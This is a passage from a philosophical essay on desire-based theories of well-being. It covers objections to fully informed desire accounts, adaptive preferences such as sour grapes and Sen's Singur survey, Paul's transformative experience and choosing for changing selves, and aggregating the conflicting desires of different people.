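Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against *revisionary* theories, which offer corrected desires as a reforming definition. Their defenders can grant that ordinary talk about value assumes independent values. They can also keep the habit of seeking information before trusting a desire, while rejecting the usual explanation of why it works. Sobel points out that several leading defenders of corrected desires, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, offered their theories as revisionary. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that corrected desires are what we already mean by "good". Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that Sobel's reply had not met the challenge to theories that make this claim.

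### Whether anyone could know what every life is like

If information is meant to show people what their options are really like, it matters whether anyone could find this out. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no one could do so for whole lives, so defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable. A written report about a life leaves out what people can learn only by living it. A fully informed version of a woman would therefore need first-hand knowledge of every life she might lead, and Sobel considers two ways she could get it.

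On the serial model, she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, but her memories of the earlier lives change the later ones. In his later article, Sobel gives the example of comparing all of one's possible first kisses. Someone who remembers a hundred kisses can't find out what the next one would be like as a first kiss. Likewise, a woman who remembers being a film star can't find out what it is like to live in a village and never wonder about anywhere else.

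On the amnesia model, she forgets each life before starting the next, so every first kiss feels like her first. But she still has to compare the lives. Suppose that as a nun she rates her life 9 out of 10, and as a stock trader she rates it 8. The nun may be scoring peace of mind and the trader excitement, so we can't conclude that the nun's life is better for her. We could restore all her memories and ask her to rate the lives again. Her answer would then depend on what sort of person she had become, and after thousands of lives she might not resemble the woman whose good we wanted to know. Sobel also suspected that the strain would drive her mad.

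Connie Rosati published a similar argument the following year. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin, 1995), a review of her article of the same name, explains how choosing a life differs from choosing an ice cream. You don't acquire different tastes by eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach. But someone deciding whether to be attentive to other people's feelings or to live in "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people have to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that no independent personality would be left to prefer either.

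One might reply that these are limits of human psychology, and that an ideal advisor doesn't have to be human. Perhaps a mind with a much better memory could know exactly what it is like to be obtuse without becoming obtuse. People can already do something like this. A woman who has lost her faith may remember very well what it was like to believe and pray. Norlin thinks that Rosati raises hard problems about imagining such an advisor but doesn't prove that one is impossible. Still, someone can remember an experience accurately without knowing how to judge it. If the woman is now embarrassed by the comfort she found in prayer, her embarrassment could be an insight into her old life or a failure to appreciate it.

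A more modest defence is that the theory doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. We don't need to have lived either life to know that almost anyone would be worse off in prison with permanent toothache than as a healthy gardener. If different informed versions of a woman disagree about whether the convent or the trading floor is better for her, perhaps neither is. Railton already allows that a person can have several equally good options. However, the theory then has no answer for many of the decisions people find hardest, such as whether to enter a convent, because these are often the ones that would change them most.

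### Different ways of presenting the same facts

Brandt's theory requires people to represent the relevant information to themselves as vividly as possible. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) objects that even when people can easily learn the facts, they can represent the same facts vividly in different ways, and these can affect what they want differently.

Brandt wanted the facts alone to correct a person's desires, but their effect can depend on how they are presented. Suppose a student is deciding whether to become a surgeon. He could learn about an operation from a film shot over the surgeon's shoulder, or from a patient's description of waking up without pain for the first time in years. Both are vivid and accurate, but the film might put him off while the patient's story might inspire him. The facts don't determine which presentation to use.

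Brandt could require the student to both watch the film and hear the patient. But if he watches the film ten times and hears the patient once, he may end up with different desires than if he did the reverse. Sobel's idea of an accurate forecast is more helpful. If the purpose is to show the student what being a surgeon would be like for him, we can reject a film with ominous music, because he won't hear any while he operates.

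But some facts that matter to people will never be part of their experience. Suppose the student's research would eventually save 5,000 people he will never meet. A statistic might leave him unmoved, while photographs of a few of them might move him deeply. He wouldn't experience saving them, so we can't ask which way of picturing them is truest to the experience.

The order in which people learn things can also affect their corrected desires. Suppose a woman will spend one year in a monastery and one year at an investment bank. She may find the bank shallow if she goes to the monastery first, or the monastery dull if she goes to the bank first. She has the same two kinds of experience either way, but what she wants afterwards may depend on which came first. Ice cream testers can vary the order of the flavours and average the results, but it isn't clear that averaging the woman's two possible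 sets of desires would tell her how to live.

To get a single answer, theorists have to specify the process more exactly. Sobel quotes Arthur Ripstein's argument that there is "no way to choose between" the many possible idealizations without considering the results they give. If theorists choose a process because they like its results, they are relying on their own opinions about what is good to get the answer. Sobel answers that we can judge a process by how accurately it shows people their options. We can use this test to exclude some processes, such as ones that use ominous music, but not to decide whether the woman should start with the monastery or the bank.

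Perhaps a person should choose for herself how her desires are corrected. Rosati later proposed something like this. Sobel describes the proposal as using the desires we would have under conditions that we find authoritative when we are sober and aware. If a woman trusts what she wants after a long walk more than what she wants after an argument, we could then judge what is good for her by what she wants after the walk. But she might be mistaken or undecided about which conditions to trust. We could ask what she would think if she were better informed, but then we would need to decide how to inform her. If we instead accept the conditions she trusts now, we treat one of her uncorrected attitudes as beyond criticism.

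Theorists also have to decide which facts count as information. They can't include facts about what is good for people, because the definition would then imply only that a thing is good if someone who knew what was good would want it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reports Sarch's complaint that such theories become "unilluminating" if the required information includes the true theory of welfare. A naturalist can avoid this by allowing only facts that don't concern value, such as what cherries do to someone with an allergy. But Fumagalli also reports that McQuillin and Sugden consider the ideas of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative". If they are right, theorists can't specify the advisor without making value judgements.

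Defenders probably have to accept that some questions about a person's good have no single answer. The definition is still useful in simpler cases. Any sensible way of informing the man with the cherry allergy would lead him to avoid the pie, whether he saw a photograph of a rash or read a table of symptoms. The difficulty is greatest when a person has several serious aims and no settled way of weighing them, because they may know everything each aim involves and still not know how much of one to give up for another.

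### Why the advisor's wishes should matter

A person could accept that her ideal advisor has a definite wish for her and still ask why she should care. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and she argues that an advisor's wishes may not. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathize with her friends to understand how uncomfortable she makes them, and so may want her to be more tactful. But if she lacks empathy herself, the advisor's wish may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want a chocolate pie.

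Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted. Many probably would, at least at first. A woman who learned that her fully informed self wanted her to leave her job would wonder what that self knew. Often she could find out, and the information itself would change her mind. The tactless woman is a harder case because she may not be able to take in the information that moved her advisor.

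Rosati also argues that the full-information account ties people to their current motives, so it can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Someone can have ideals that conflict with most of what moves them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can treat these ideals as part of a person's motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her advisor will take this wish into account. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help if she has never wished to be different.

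The advisor may also have changed in a way that the facts didn't require. Shemmer imagines a fully informed version of himself who undergoes a religious conversion. The information makes converting reasonable but not rationally required. The convert wants the actual Shemmer to convert too, but this doesn't make it reasonable for the actual Shemmer to do so. Shemmer therefore suggests that advisors should recommend only what they could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. This excludes the convert's advice. Shemmer builds his best interpretation of Railton's theory on this idea, but argues that even this interpretation conflicts with our ordinary judgements about well-being.

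So far we have assumed that the advisor wishes the person well, but being fully informed doesn't guarantee it. Shemmer gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John wants this for his own sake, so his desire doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an advisor wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the actual person, we should conclude that he perversely wanted that person to suffer, not that hard work was good for the person. In 1994, Sobel raised the even more disturbing possibility that the advisor might find our ignorant lives so contemptible that he would wish us dead.

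Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence toward people involves trying to promote their good, which is what we are trying to define. Shemmer thinks it would also be circular to tell the advisor to recommend whatever the actual person would enjoy. This is less clear, since psychologists can measure enjoyment without a theory of well-being. The drawback is that what is good for people would then depend on enjoyment, and not just on informed desire.

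Railton's wording suggests another solution, because he asks what the advisor would want if he were in the actual person's place. John would think twice about demanding more work on the path if he were about to become his neighbour, so self-interest might replace benevolence. But self-interest wouldn't remove the advisor's contempt. Some healthy people say they would rather die than live with severe dementia, even if they would be cheerful. An advisor who knew everything might feel the same way about becoming one of us.

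It may be possible to describe concern for others without mentioning their good. A toddler who brings her blanket to a crying friend cares about him, presumably without having a theory of well-being. A naturalist could require the advisor to be in the same psychological state. That probably avoids the circularity, but it may not produce a single answer. A strict parent and an indulgent one can love the same child and know the same facts about her, yet want different things for her.

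Don Loeb argued in 1995 that trusting a fully informed self has a more basic problem. In a remark that Fumagalli quotes, he says that this counterpart would be so different from the person that it is "hard to see how his motivations" could be relevant to that person's good, even when those motivations concern the person. A theorist could keep the two closer together by supplying less information, such as only what the science of the person's time can provide. But Loeb thinks that people's good would then depend implausibly on when they lived. In 1800, many doctors bled patients who had a fever. If a person's good depended on the best science of the day, being bled might have been good for a patient in 1800 and bad for his great-grandson with the same fever. Supplying less information may therefore leave serious mistakes uncorrected, even if it keeps the counterpart closer to the person.

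Loeb's dilemma is a much more serious problem for a theory about which whole life is best for someone than for one about what they should drink. Lonnie, who craved milk while dehydrated, needed to know one fact about his body, and learning it would not have made him a very different person. But someone who needed first-hand knowledge of life as a nun, a stock trader and a film star might have to become almost unrecognizable to get it.

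### What informed people might still want

Even if the advisor were possible, well disposed and close to the actual person, the definition might still give the wrong answers. Rawls imagines a man who is clever enough to earn a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation. Perhaps the man is afraid of people and counts grass to avoid them, in which case understanding this fear might change what he wants. But if it is his nature to enjoy only counting, and this cannot be changed, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

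Many people doubt that a life spent counting grass is good for the man, because he has no friends and does nothing worthwhile with his talent. They may partly be doubting that his life is admirable, which is a different question. It would be kinder for his sister to bring him a folding chair than to drag him to a party he would hate, but this shows only that counting is best for him as he is. Parents of a newborn would surely hope, for the child's own sake, that she would grow up to enjoy friendship and not only counting grass. The definition has trouble explaining this hope, because the child might get everything she wanted in either life.

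Parfit devised a stranger case, about a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He cares about pain on other days in the ordinary way, and when Tuesday comes he minds his present pain as much as anyone. But on Monday, he would choose an agonizing operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about how much the operations will hurt, about who will suffer, or about Tuesdays. Parfit thought that this preference was irrational, but if the man's indifference survives full information, a definition based on what he would want on Monday implies that the agonizing operation is better for him.

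In 2009, the philosopher Sharon Street argued that this kind of rational indifference is possible. She thinks we condemn such people too readily because we picture them only sketchily. If we imagine in detail someone whose attitudes really are coherent, we may decide that they are very different from us and that different things matter to them, not that they are making a mistake.

Filling in the details of Parfit's case gives her reply some support. On Tuesday, the man will desperately want the pain to stop and regret having chosen the operation. His desires on Monday and Tuesday conflict, so a definition doesn't have to use only Monday's. On Heathwood's accounting, Tuesday's desire counts against the operation, and a theorist who prefers corrected desires could also consider what an informed version of the man would want on each day. If we remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't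 mind his pain on Tuesday either, it is no longer clear that he is in agony, since much of what makes agony so bad is how strongly people want it to end.

This removes only some of the force of Parfit's example. Defenders of corrected desires still have to accept that if an informed and coherent person did not care at all about some future suffering, avoiding it would not be part of that person's good. Critics find this unbelievable. Defenders can reply that the alternative is also strange, because it implies that something can be good for people who would remain completely indifferent to it however well they understood it. Railton meant to exclude this possibility by requiring that people's good be something they could find attractive.

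### Requiring less information

Many of these difficulties come from demanding too much information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it meant everything the person was capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting theory. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which people are free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to them. Fumagalli similarly distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from *informed* ones, which people can form using accurate information and careful judgement. He thinks the usual objections defeat theories based on ideal preferences but not informed ones, and that the amount of information needed can vary with the person and the decision.

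Sobel mentions an even weaker requirement from Bernard Williams's theory of reasons for action, which is only that people have no false beliefs. This would correct the desire of the feverish patient in 1800, who wrongly believed that bleeding would help him, without teaching him modern medicine. But it wouldn't help someone who didn't want pineapple because he had never tasted it, since he is ignorant rather than mistaken.

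Only theories that require full information need someone who knows every possible life first-hand. A woman who wants to buy a used car can correct that desire by reading a mechanic's report. The report won't make her unrecognizable to herself or lead her to despise her former self, so requiring less information also weakens most of the objections about authority. It doesn't remove them entirely, because a religious conversion like the one Shemmer describes could follow from an ordinary amount of reading.

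The other objections apply to every version of the theory. Enoch's question arises as soon as a theorist corrects a single belief, and he even asks a similar question of Hubin, who only selects from people's actual desires. Velleman's problem arises whenever a fact can be presented in two ways, as when the mechanic can show that brakes are worn with a measurement or with a photograph of a crash. Requiring less information doesn't change the verdict on the man who counts blades of grass, because he may already know what he is missing.

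## Desires shaped by circumstance or changed by getting what one wanted

Rawls supposed that it was in the grass counter's nature to enjoy only counting. Suppose instead that he grew up in an institution with a large lawn, no books and hardly any visitors. If we asked whether he wanted friends, or wished he cared about something else, he might think it over carefully and say no, just as Rawls's man would. But his upbringing shaped both his love of counting and the standards by which he judges it, so his approval is much less reassuring.

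Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting to restricted options. Such preferences are a problem for anyone who defines good as what people desire. The usual response is to ask what people want on reflection, but the same restrictions may have shaped how they reflect.

### The fox and the grapes

The standard account comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are too green. Elster uses it against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On their view, a farmer who fenced off the vineyard would do the fox no harm, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preferences hardly justify the fence.

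*The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, from LibreTexts, explains that on Elster's account the fox doesn't notice himself adjusting. Wanting something you know you can't have is painful, and giving up the desire relieves the pain.

People can also adjust their desires on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. A runner who has ruined her knee might stop following race results and swim every morning until she loves it. She does this knowingly and doesn't have to tell herself that running was never much fun. Elster quotes Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes.

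The fox in the fable falsely believes the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. A fox who had simply stopped wanting grapes would be harder to help, because he could know exactly how sweet they are and still not care. A theory that corrects desires by supplying information might therefore leave him indifferent.

### Contentment with very little

The economist Amartya Sen argued that circumstances shape people's desires on a large scale. He cited a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. He thought people with no hope of a better life, such as landless labourers and housewives under their husbands' control, learn to want only what they can get and to take pleasure in small mercies.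 If we measured well-being by how many of their desires people satisfied, a labourer who wanted only his evening rice could rank above a rich man who longed for a yacht. Sen concluded that satisfied desire is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it recorded what the widows said about their health, not what they wanted. A widow who badly wants to be well may still not complain, because she sees no point in it.

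A similar doubt applies to the best-known case from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* an Indian woman, Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot, especially while she still hoped to have children. She did not see it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. In an article of the same title, *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are "bad bases for social policy". She proposes a list of central capabilities, things people should be able to do and be whether or not they ask for them.

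Vasanti never wanted the abuse. On Heathwood's account, every blow frustrated her desire not to be hurt, so the desire theory already implies that her marriage was going badly for her. Her circumstances had instead changed her idea of what she could demand. Her case is therefore a strong objection to a policy of waiting for complaints before helping, but a weaker one to a theory that counts all her desires.

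The philosopher has more trouble when the desire is missing. A girl whose family never sent her to school may have no wish to read. He can point out that reading would get her other things she wants, such as better wages, and that she might love it if she tried it, as Sobel might love pineapple. These replies cover most real cases. But if she would live contentedly without books and would never come to want them, he has to accept that she loses nothing by being illiterate, a conclusion Sen and Nussbaum would reject.

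### Judging other people's contentment

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks outsiders are too quick to explain away disabled people's contentment. Many disabled people say their lives are good and they don't wish to be different. Someone who is sure they have merely adapted to their circumstances can dismiss anything they say, because the happier they sound, the more thoroughly they seem to have adapted.

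Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison of common views about disability with earlier prejudices. Most people today think it is common sense that being disabled is less good than not being disabled. In the 1950s, most people thought the same about being gay, and Europeans in the 1200s probably thought the same about being female. The comparison shows that people's confidence in their view of disability is poor evidence for it, though it doesn't prove the view wrong. Forecasting studies give another reason for caution, since people who imagine a misfortune tend to overlook how well they would adjust to it.

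Barnes also has a more exact objection, which is that we need grounds for believing deafness is worse for a deaf woman before we can call her contentment adaptive. Sen and Nussbaum call a preference adaptive when restricted options have shifted it toward something *worse*, so the claim that she has adapted can't be our reason for believing that deafness is worse for her.

Donald Bruckner defends adapted preferences more broadly. He argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. For example, a girl who grows too tall for ballet might train as a physiotherapist and come to like this work more than she ever liked dancing. It would be strange to give her preference less weight because she formed it after losing another option. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones by whether the person would endorse the preference. The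 physiotherapist would endorse hers, but the fox would probably disown his if he saw why he had decided the grapes were sour.

Outsiders can also misread what a preference is about. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of ordinary people's opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence, notes that some theorists think women who accept abuse must be irrational or lack autonomy, while others think acceptance can be a sound response to the available alternatives. If leaving would mean losing her home and her children, a woman may reasonably prefer to stay. Her preference is between staying and leaving on those terms, and she can have it without being content with the violence, just as a student can stay on TikTok without being glad it exists.

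### Whether "adaptive" already means "bad"

Anyone who defines good by desire would like to exclude the desire of the institution's grass counter without first deciding which lives are good. A test that looks only at what caused a preference excludes far too much, because nearly everyone's tastes in food, work and company depend on what was available when they were young, and most of those tastes seem harmless. Bruckner's test doesn't exclude the grass counter's desire, because he sincerely endorses his counting. Nussbaum can exclude it by appealing to her list. But Terlazzo describes Nussbaum's account as perfectionist, meaning that it relies on a view of what is good for people whatever they want, so a desire theorist who adopted it would no longer be defining good by desire.

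Begon argues that people confuse two complaints about adaptive preferences: that they are a bad guide to what is best for a person, and that they are a bad guide to what society owes that person. We can believe that a town should build ramps and schools for everyone, including people who have never missed them, without calling those people irrational. This distinction supports much of what Nussbaum wants from governments, but it leaves open what is good for the grass counter.

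Elster proposed a more promising test, which distinguishes resignation from learning by whether a preference would reverse. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she has only resigned herself to it, she will probably prefer the village again once she moves back, but if she has learned what cities offer, she will go on missing the city. We can apply this test without deciding whether cities are good.

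To apply the test to the grass counter, we would give him books and company for a few years and then ask him what he wants. Vasanti in effect took this test when she left her marriage, and she is now firm in her judgment of it. The test could also support Barnes. If people who have lived both with and without a disability are happy to stay as they are, we have little reason to call their preference sour grapes.

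However, a few years of books and company might change what the grass counter wants, not just reveal what he wanted all along. We would then have two judgments from him, one from before the change and one from after, each shaped by the life he had led until then.

### Experiences that nobody can preview

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people face this difficulty in some of their most ordinary decisions. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and personally transformative if it changes what you most care about. A transformative experience in her strict sense is both epistemically and personally transformative.

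*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they say you have to become one to understand. You can't tell whether they have discovered something wonderful or becoming vampires has changed what they want.

Paul thinks that having a first child is like this for most people. She compares prospective parents with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour, but she still learns something when she first sees red. Before she leaves the room, she can't know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. Paul's argument about parents runs as follows:

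1. To choose rationally between two lives by comparing them, you need at least a rough idea of how good each would be for you.
2. When people decide in the usual way, that depends largely on what each life would be like.
3. You can't know what having a child of your own would be like until you have one.
4. So you can't rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, by imagining what it would be like.

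A prospective parent faces a harder choice than a gambler who knows the prize and the odds. The gambler can work out what a bet is worth, but the parent doesn't know how good or bad parenthood would be for them. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either, because the parent would need to know how bad the worst outcome is.

Paul considers relying on statistics instead. In the studies she cites, parents were mostly no happier than other people, though the results were mixed. If a woman who had always longed for children followed these averages, she would have to set that longing aside, which Paul finds bizarre. Paul allows that people can rationally choose on other grounds, such as wanting an heir. She objects only if they claim to have compared life with and without children and picked the better one.

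Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is so mysterious. She had a sister seven years younger, whom she sometimes loved almost as a parent would, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she had her own child, parenthood felt much as she had imagined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that Harman may already have had the transformative part of the experience. That reply is consistent, but it makes Paul's conclusion depend on how much time someone has spent around babies.

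Harman also argues that you can know an experience is valuable without knowing what it is like. If everyone who opens a mysterious box reports something amazing and seems to lead a more fulfilling life afterwards, it is rational to open the box. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for her, so the choice isn't authentically her own. This lack of authenticity may be a loss, but it doesn't make the choice irrational.

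### Two selves who each prefer their own life

Better foresight would not remove the other half of the problem, which is that the experience changes what people care about. Suppose Ines, a violinist of thirty, somehow knows exactly how strongly she would want each life, now and later:

| | Touring without a child | Raising a child |
|---|---|---|
| Ines at thirty | 8 | 5 |
| Ines at forty, without a child | 8 | 5 |
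| Ines at forty, with a child | 3 | 9 |

If her desires at thirty determine what is good for her, she should stay childless, by 8 to 5. Sidgwick's factual definition works this way, because it defines a person's good as what they would want *now* if they foresaw everything. Some people want their present values to have this authority. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. But under the same rule, a twelve-year-old's vow never to marry would determine what is good for her at forty.

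If her later desires determine which choice is better, the answer depends on what she does. If she has a child, she will prefer having one, by 9 to 3, and if she doesn't, she will prefer not having one, by 8 to 5. She will approve of either choice once she has made it, so she can't use that approval to decide between them.

Harman shows that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason to do something. A fourteen-year-old girl could correctly predict that if she had a baby now, she would love it and be glad she had it, but it doesn't follow that she should have one now. Once the child exists, her love makes it reasonable for her to prefer that it exists, even if her own life has gone worse. Predicting that she'll be glad she studied for an exam is a better reason to study, because she already cares about passing. Harman adds that we can still trust parents who weigh what they gained and lost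 rather than simply reporting that they love their children.

A theorist could instead compare how strongly each later self wants the life she has, which favours the child by 9 to 8. Heathwood's theory lends some support to this method, because it doesn't count desires that a person no longer has when they get the thing desired. But the method favours any change that leaves people with strong desires that are easy to satisfy. This is a problem in the cases of Parfit's addictive drug and Sen's labourer, who has learned to want only his rice.

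The remaining possibility is to count both sets of desires. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew suggests that a person should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values and choose by a weighted average of what those selves want. If Ines gives her earlier and later selves equal weight, raising a child scores 7, the average of 5 and 9, and touring scores 8. If she weights them by time, with ten adult years before the choice and fifty after it, raising a child scores about 8.3. Raising a child scores higher than touring whenever her earlier self has less than a quarter of the weight, but her desires don't determine what that weight should be.

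The numbers are also open to question. We could write 2 and 6 in the bottom row instead of 3 and 9 and still represent Ines the mother as preferring her life, but touring would then win under any weighting. To justify one pair over the other, we need a way to compare the strength of desires between two selves who care about different things. Pettigrew proposes a controversial method. Paul objects that his approach treats a person's future selves like other people, whereas the problem was how to choose as someone who will *be* that future self.

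Paul draws a bleaker conclusion from a case of dementia in *Whose Preferences?*. Mrs. Black once said that she would not want life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognize her family. Now she can't recognize them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul says that no higher-order preference resolves this conflict and there is "no temporally neutral fact" about what Mrs. Black prefers. An ideal advisor would not obviously help, since even with full information the earlier Mrs. Black might still refuse the treatment and the later one might still want it.

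If Paul is right, anyone who defines good as what a person desires has to specify when the person desires it. Treatment can be good for Mrs. Black relative to what she wants now and bad relative to what she wanted earlier. Perry would have accepted this, but Mrs. Black's doctor still has to decide whether to treat her.

### Choosing without a neutral judge

Some philosophers accept that no comparison settles such choices and look for another way to make them well. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions before Paul did, thought that people could at least act reasonably by making the change smaller and easier to undo. For example, a couple can live together before they marry. This works less well for parenthood, because people can't have a child on a trial basis.

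Paul suggests that people should choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Ines can know at thirty whether she wants that. Critics reply that curiosity is a poor reason to have a child, and that it gives no guidance to someone choosing between two lives that would both transform her.

Ruth Chang argues that when a person's other reasons don't settle a choice, she can give herself a reason by committing to one option. Ines could commit to raising a child and so become someone for whom that is the rational choice. A desire theorist might welcome this, because Ines's commitment would be a fact about her own attitudes. But she could equally have committed to touring, so Chang's account doesn't imply that touring would have been a mistake.

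Agnes Callard doubts that the break between the two selves is usually so sharp. Someone who wants to appreciate wine starts with only a vague idea of what she will find in it, and acts on that idea while she learns. Prospective parents often spend years thinking about children and learning what they can. If Ines has been doing this, the mother she becomes is partly someone she was trying to be.

Gradual change isn't enough to make the later self's judgment trustworthy, because people can also become resigned to a bad marriage little by little. Unlike the fox, who never set out to dislike grapes, Callard's learner is trying to acquire the values she ends up with. She can say what she was aiming at, as can the injured runner who teaches herself to love swimming.

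## Whose desires count when people want different things

Ines may want a different life at forty than she did at thirty, but she is still the same person. When different people want different things, it is even less clear whose desires should determine what is good.

Suppose three sisters have inherited their mother's house. They can sell it, rent it out or keep it for family holidays, and they rank the options as follows:

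| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sell | Rent out | Keep |
| Bea | Rent out | Keep | Sell |
| Cleo | Keep | Sell | Rent out |

If good is what people desire, we can specify which people in at least three ways. We could make good relative to each person, so that selling is best for Ana and renting is best for her sister Bea. We could call something good only if nearly everyone wants it, in which case no option is best. Or we could combine the sisters' desires into one ranking, but we would need a rule for doing so.

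### Relative to each person, or to "us"

The easiest choice to defend is to define "good" relative to each person. Perry's definition already allows the sale to be good in relation to Ana's interest and bad in relation to Bea's. Pigden thinks Russell similarly defined what is good for each person as what that person desires to desire. Lewis instead wrote "we", meaning the people who share the speaker's dispositions.

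*The Case against Evaluative Realism* (López de Sa 2006) defends a version of this theory in which "we", on a particular question, are the people disposed to value the thing exactly as the speaker does. So "we" might include all three sisters when Ana talks about honesty, but only Ana when she talks about the house.

On this reading, "we" can never have conflicting values, because anyone disposed to value something different isn't one of us. The theory puts people who disagree into different groups and gives no way to choose between the groups. If Ana still valued selling the house and Cleo still valued keeping it after both had imagined every option as fully as possible, each could truthfully call her own choice good.

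Yet they would seem to disagree. López de Sa explains this by saying that people who argue about values assume they are alike. If Ana and Cleo are alike, one of them must be wrong, so it makes sense for them to argue. In *Disagreeing in context*, Marques (2015) doubts that this explanation is enough. When two people argue about whether a woman who has won a million dollars is rich, the disagreement disappears once they see that they have different standards of wealth. But if one excellent cook calls cow's tongue disgusting and another calls it delicious, they seem to disagree even to people who know that their tastes differ. Marques suggests that their attitudes conflict, and that we notice such conflicts because they make it harder for people to coordinate. The sisters have this problem, because even if they all agreed that selling is good for Ana and keeping is good for Cleo, they would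 still have to decide what to do with their one house.

The philosopher Michael Smith raised a different worry in a paper for the same symposium as Lewis's, also called *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Suppose I care about justice and you care only about yourself. If we differ only in what we are disposed to care about, Smith thinks I have no more reason to disapprove of you than a citizen of Leningrad has to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. I may dislike you, but you aren't making a mistake. Smith therefore preferred to define what is right as what all rational creatures would desire if they reasoned correctly. He accepted that if no principles of reason would lead them to the same desires, then strictly speaking nothing is right. Lewis thought it "won't help to juggle terms" by treating a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality. He seems correct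 that relabelling a disposition doesn't make more people have it. But if value is relative to groups, we still can't say that a selfish person has the wrong values, only that their values differ from ours.

### What nearly everyone wants

If we called good only what nearly everyone wants, such as food, company and freedom from pain, and treated the rest as a matter of taste, we would exclude a great deal. Most people have no interest in chess, for instance, but it would be odd to conclude that chess is not good even for those who love it.

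People can also want the same thing in a way that sets them against each other. Kant tells a joke in which King Francis I of France says he and Emperor Charles V are in complete agreement, because both want Milan. Lewis drew a related distinction in letters to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991, which Nolan discusses. If you and I both value courage, I may be trying to make sure that I am courageous while you try to make sure that you are, so we have different goals. But if we both want the world to contain as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, we have the same goal.

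Many of the most widely shared desires are for something for oneself, like the desire to be courageous. During a famine, everyone wants to eat, which is why people fight over the food. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act only where people's improved wishes agree. Those wishes would therefore have to agree about what should happen, and it would not be enough for people to want the same kinds of things for themselves.

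### Mill's step from each to all

Mill argues that people's desire for their own happiness is evidence that it is desirable. He concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore "a good to the aggregate of all persons".

Critics have long objected that this does not follow. Every player in a chess tournament wants to win, but it doesn't follow that anyone wants everybody to win. Sidgwick made the same point about happiness. If each person desires a different part of the general happiness, these desires do not add up to a desire for the whole in any one person.

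Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's and C's are too, then their sum must be a good, not that each person's happiness is a good to everyone else. This is a better argument, but it drops the words "to that person". Someone who thinks that things are good only *for* people can accept that A's happiness is good for A, and B's for B, without accepting that the sum is good for anyone. To reach Mill's conclusion, we also need to assume that whatever is good for someone is, to that extent, good without qualification. Many people find this plausible, but Mill's observation that people want their own happiness doesn't support it.

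Mill's view that desire is the only evidence of desirability makes his argument for the general happiness harder to defend. If he is right, the evidence that the general happiness is desirable would have to be that people desire it. Some people do, but Mill appeals to each person's desire for their own happiness.

### The whole and its parts

Perry holds that a whole set of interests outranks any part of it. This rule lets him compare what different people want without supposing that a group has desires of its own. In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, he applies it to societies as well as to individuals, so a society's good is greater than one member's. He thinks this is true whether or not the person comparing them prefers the society's good. He also holds that only individuals can put the public interest first, by caring more about one another's interests than about their private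 concerns.

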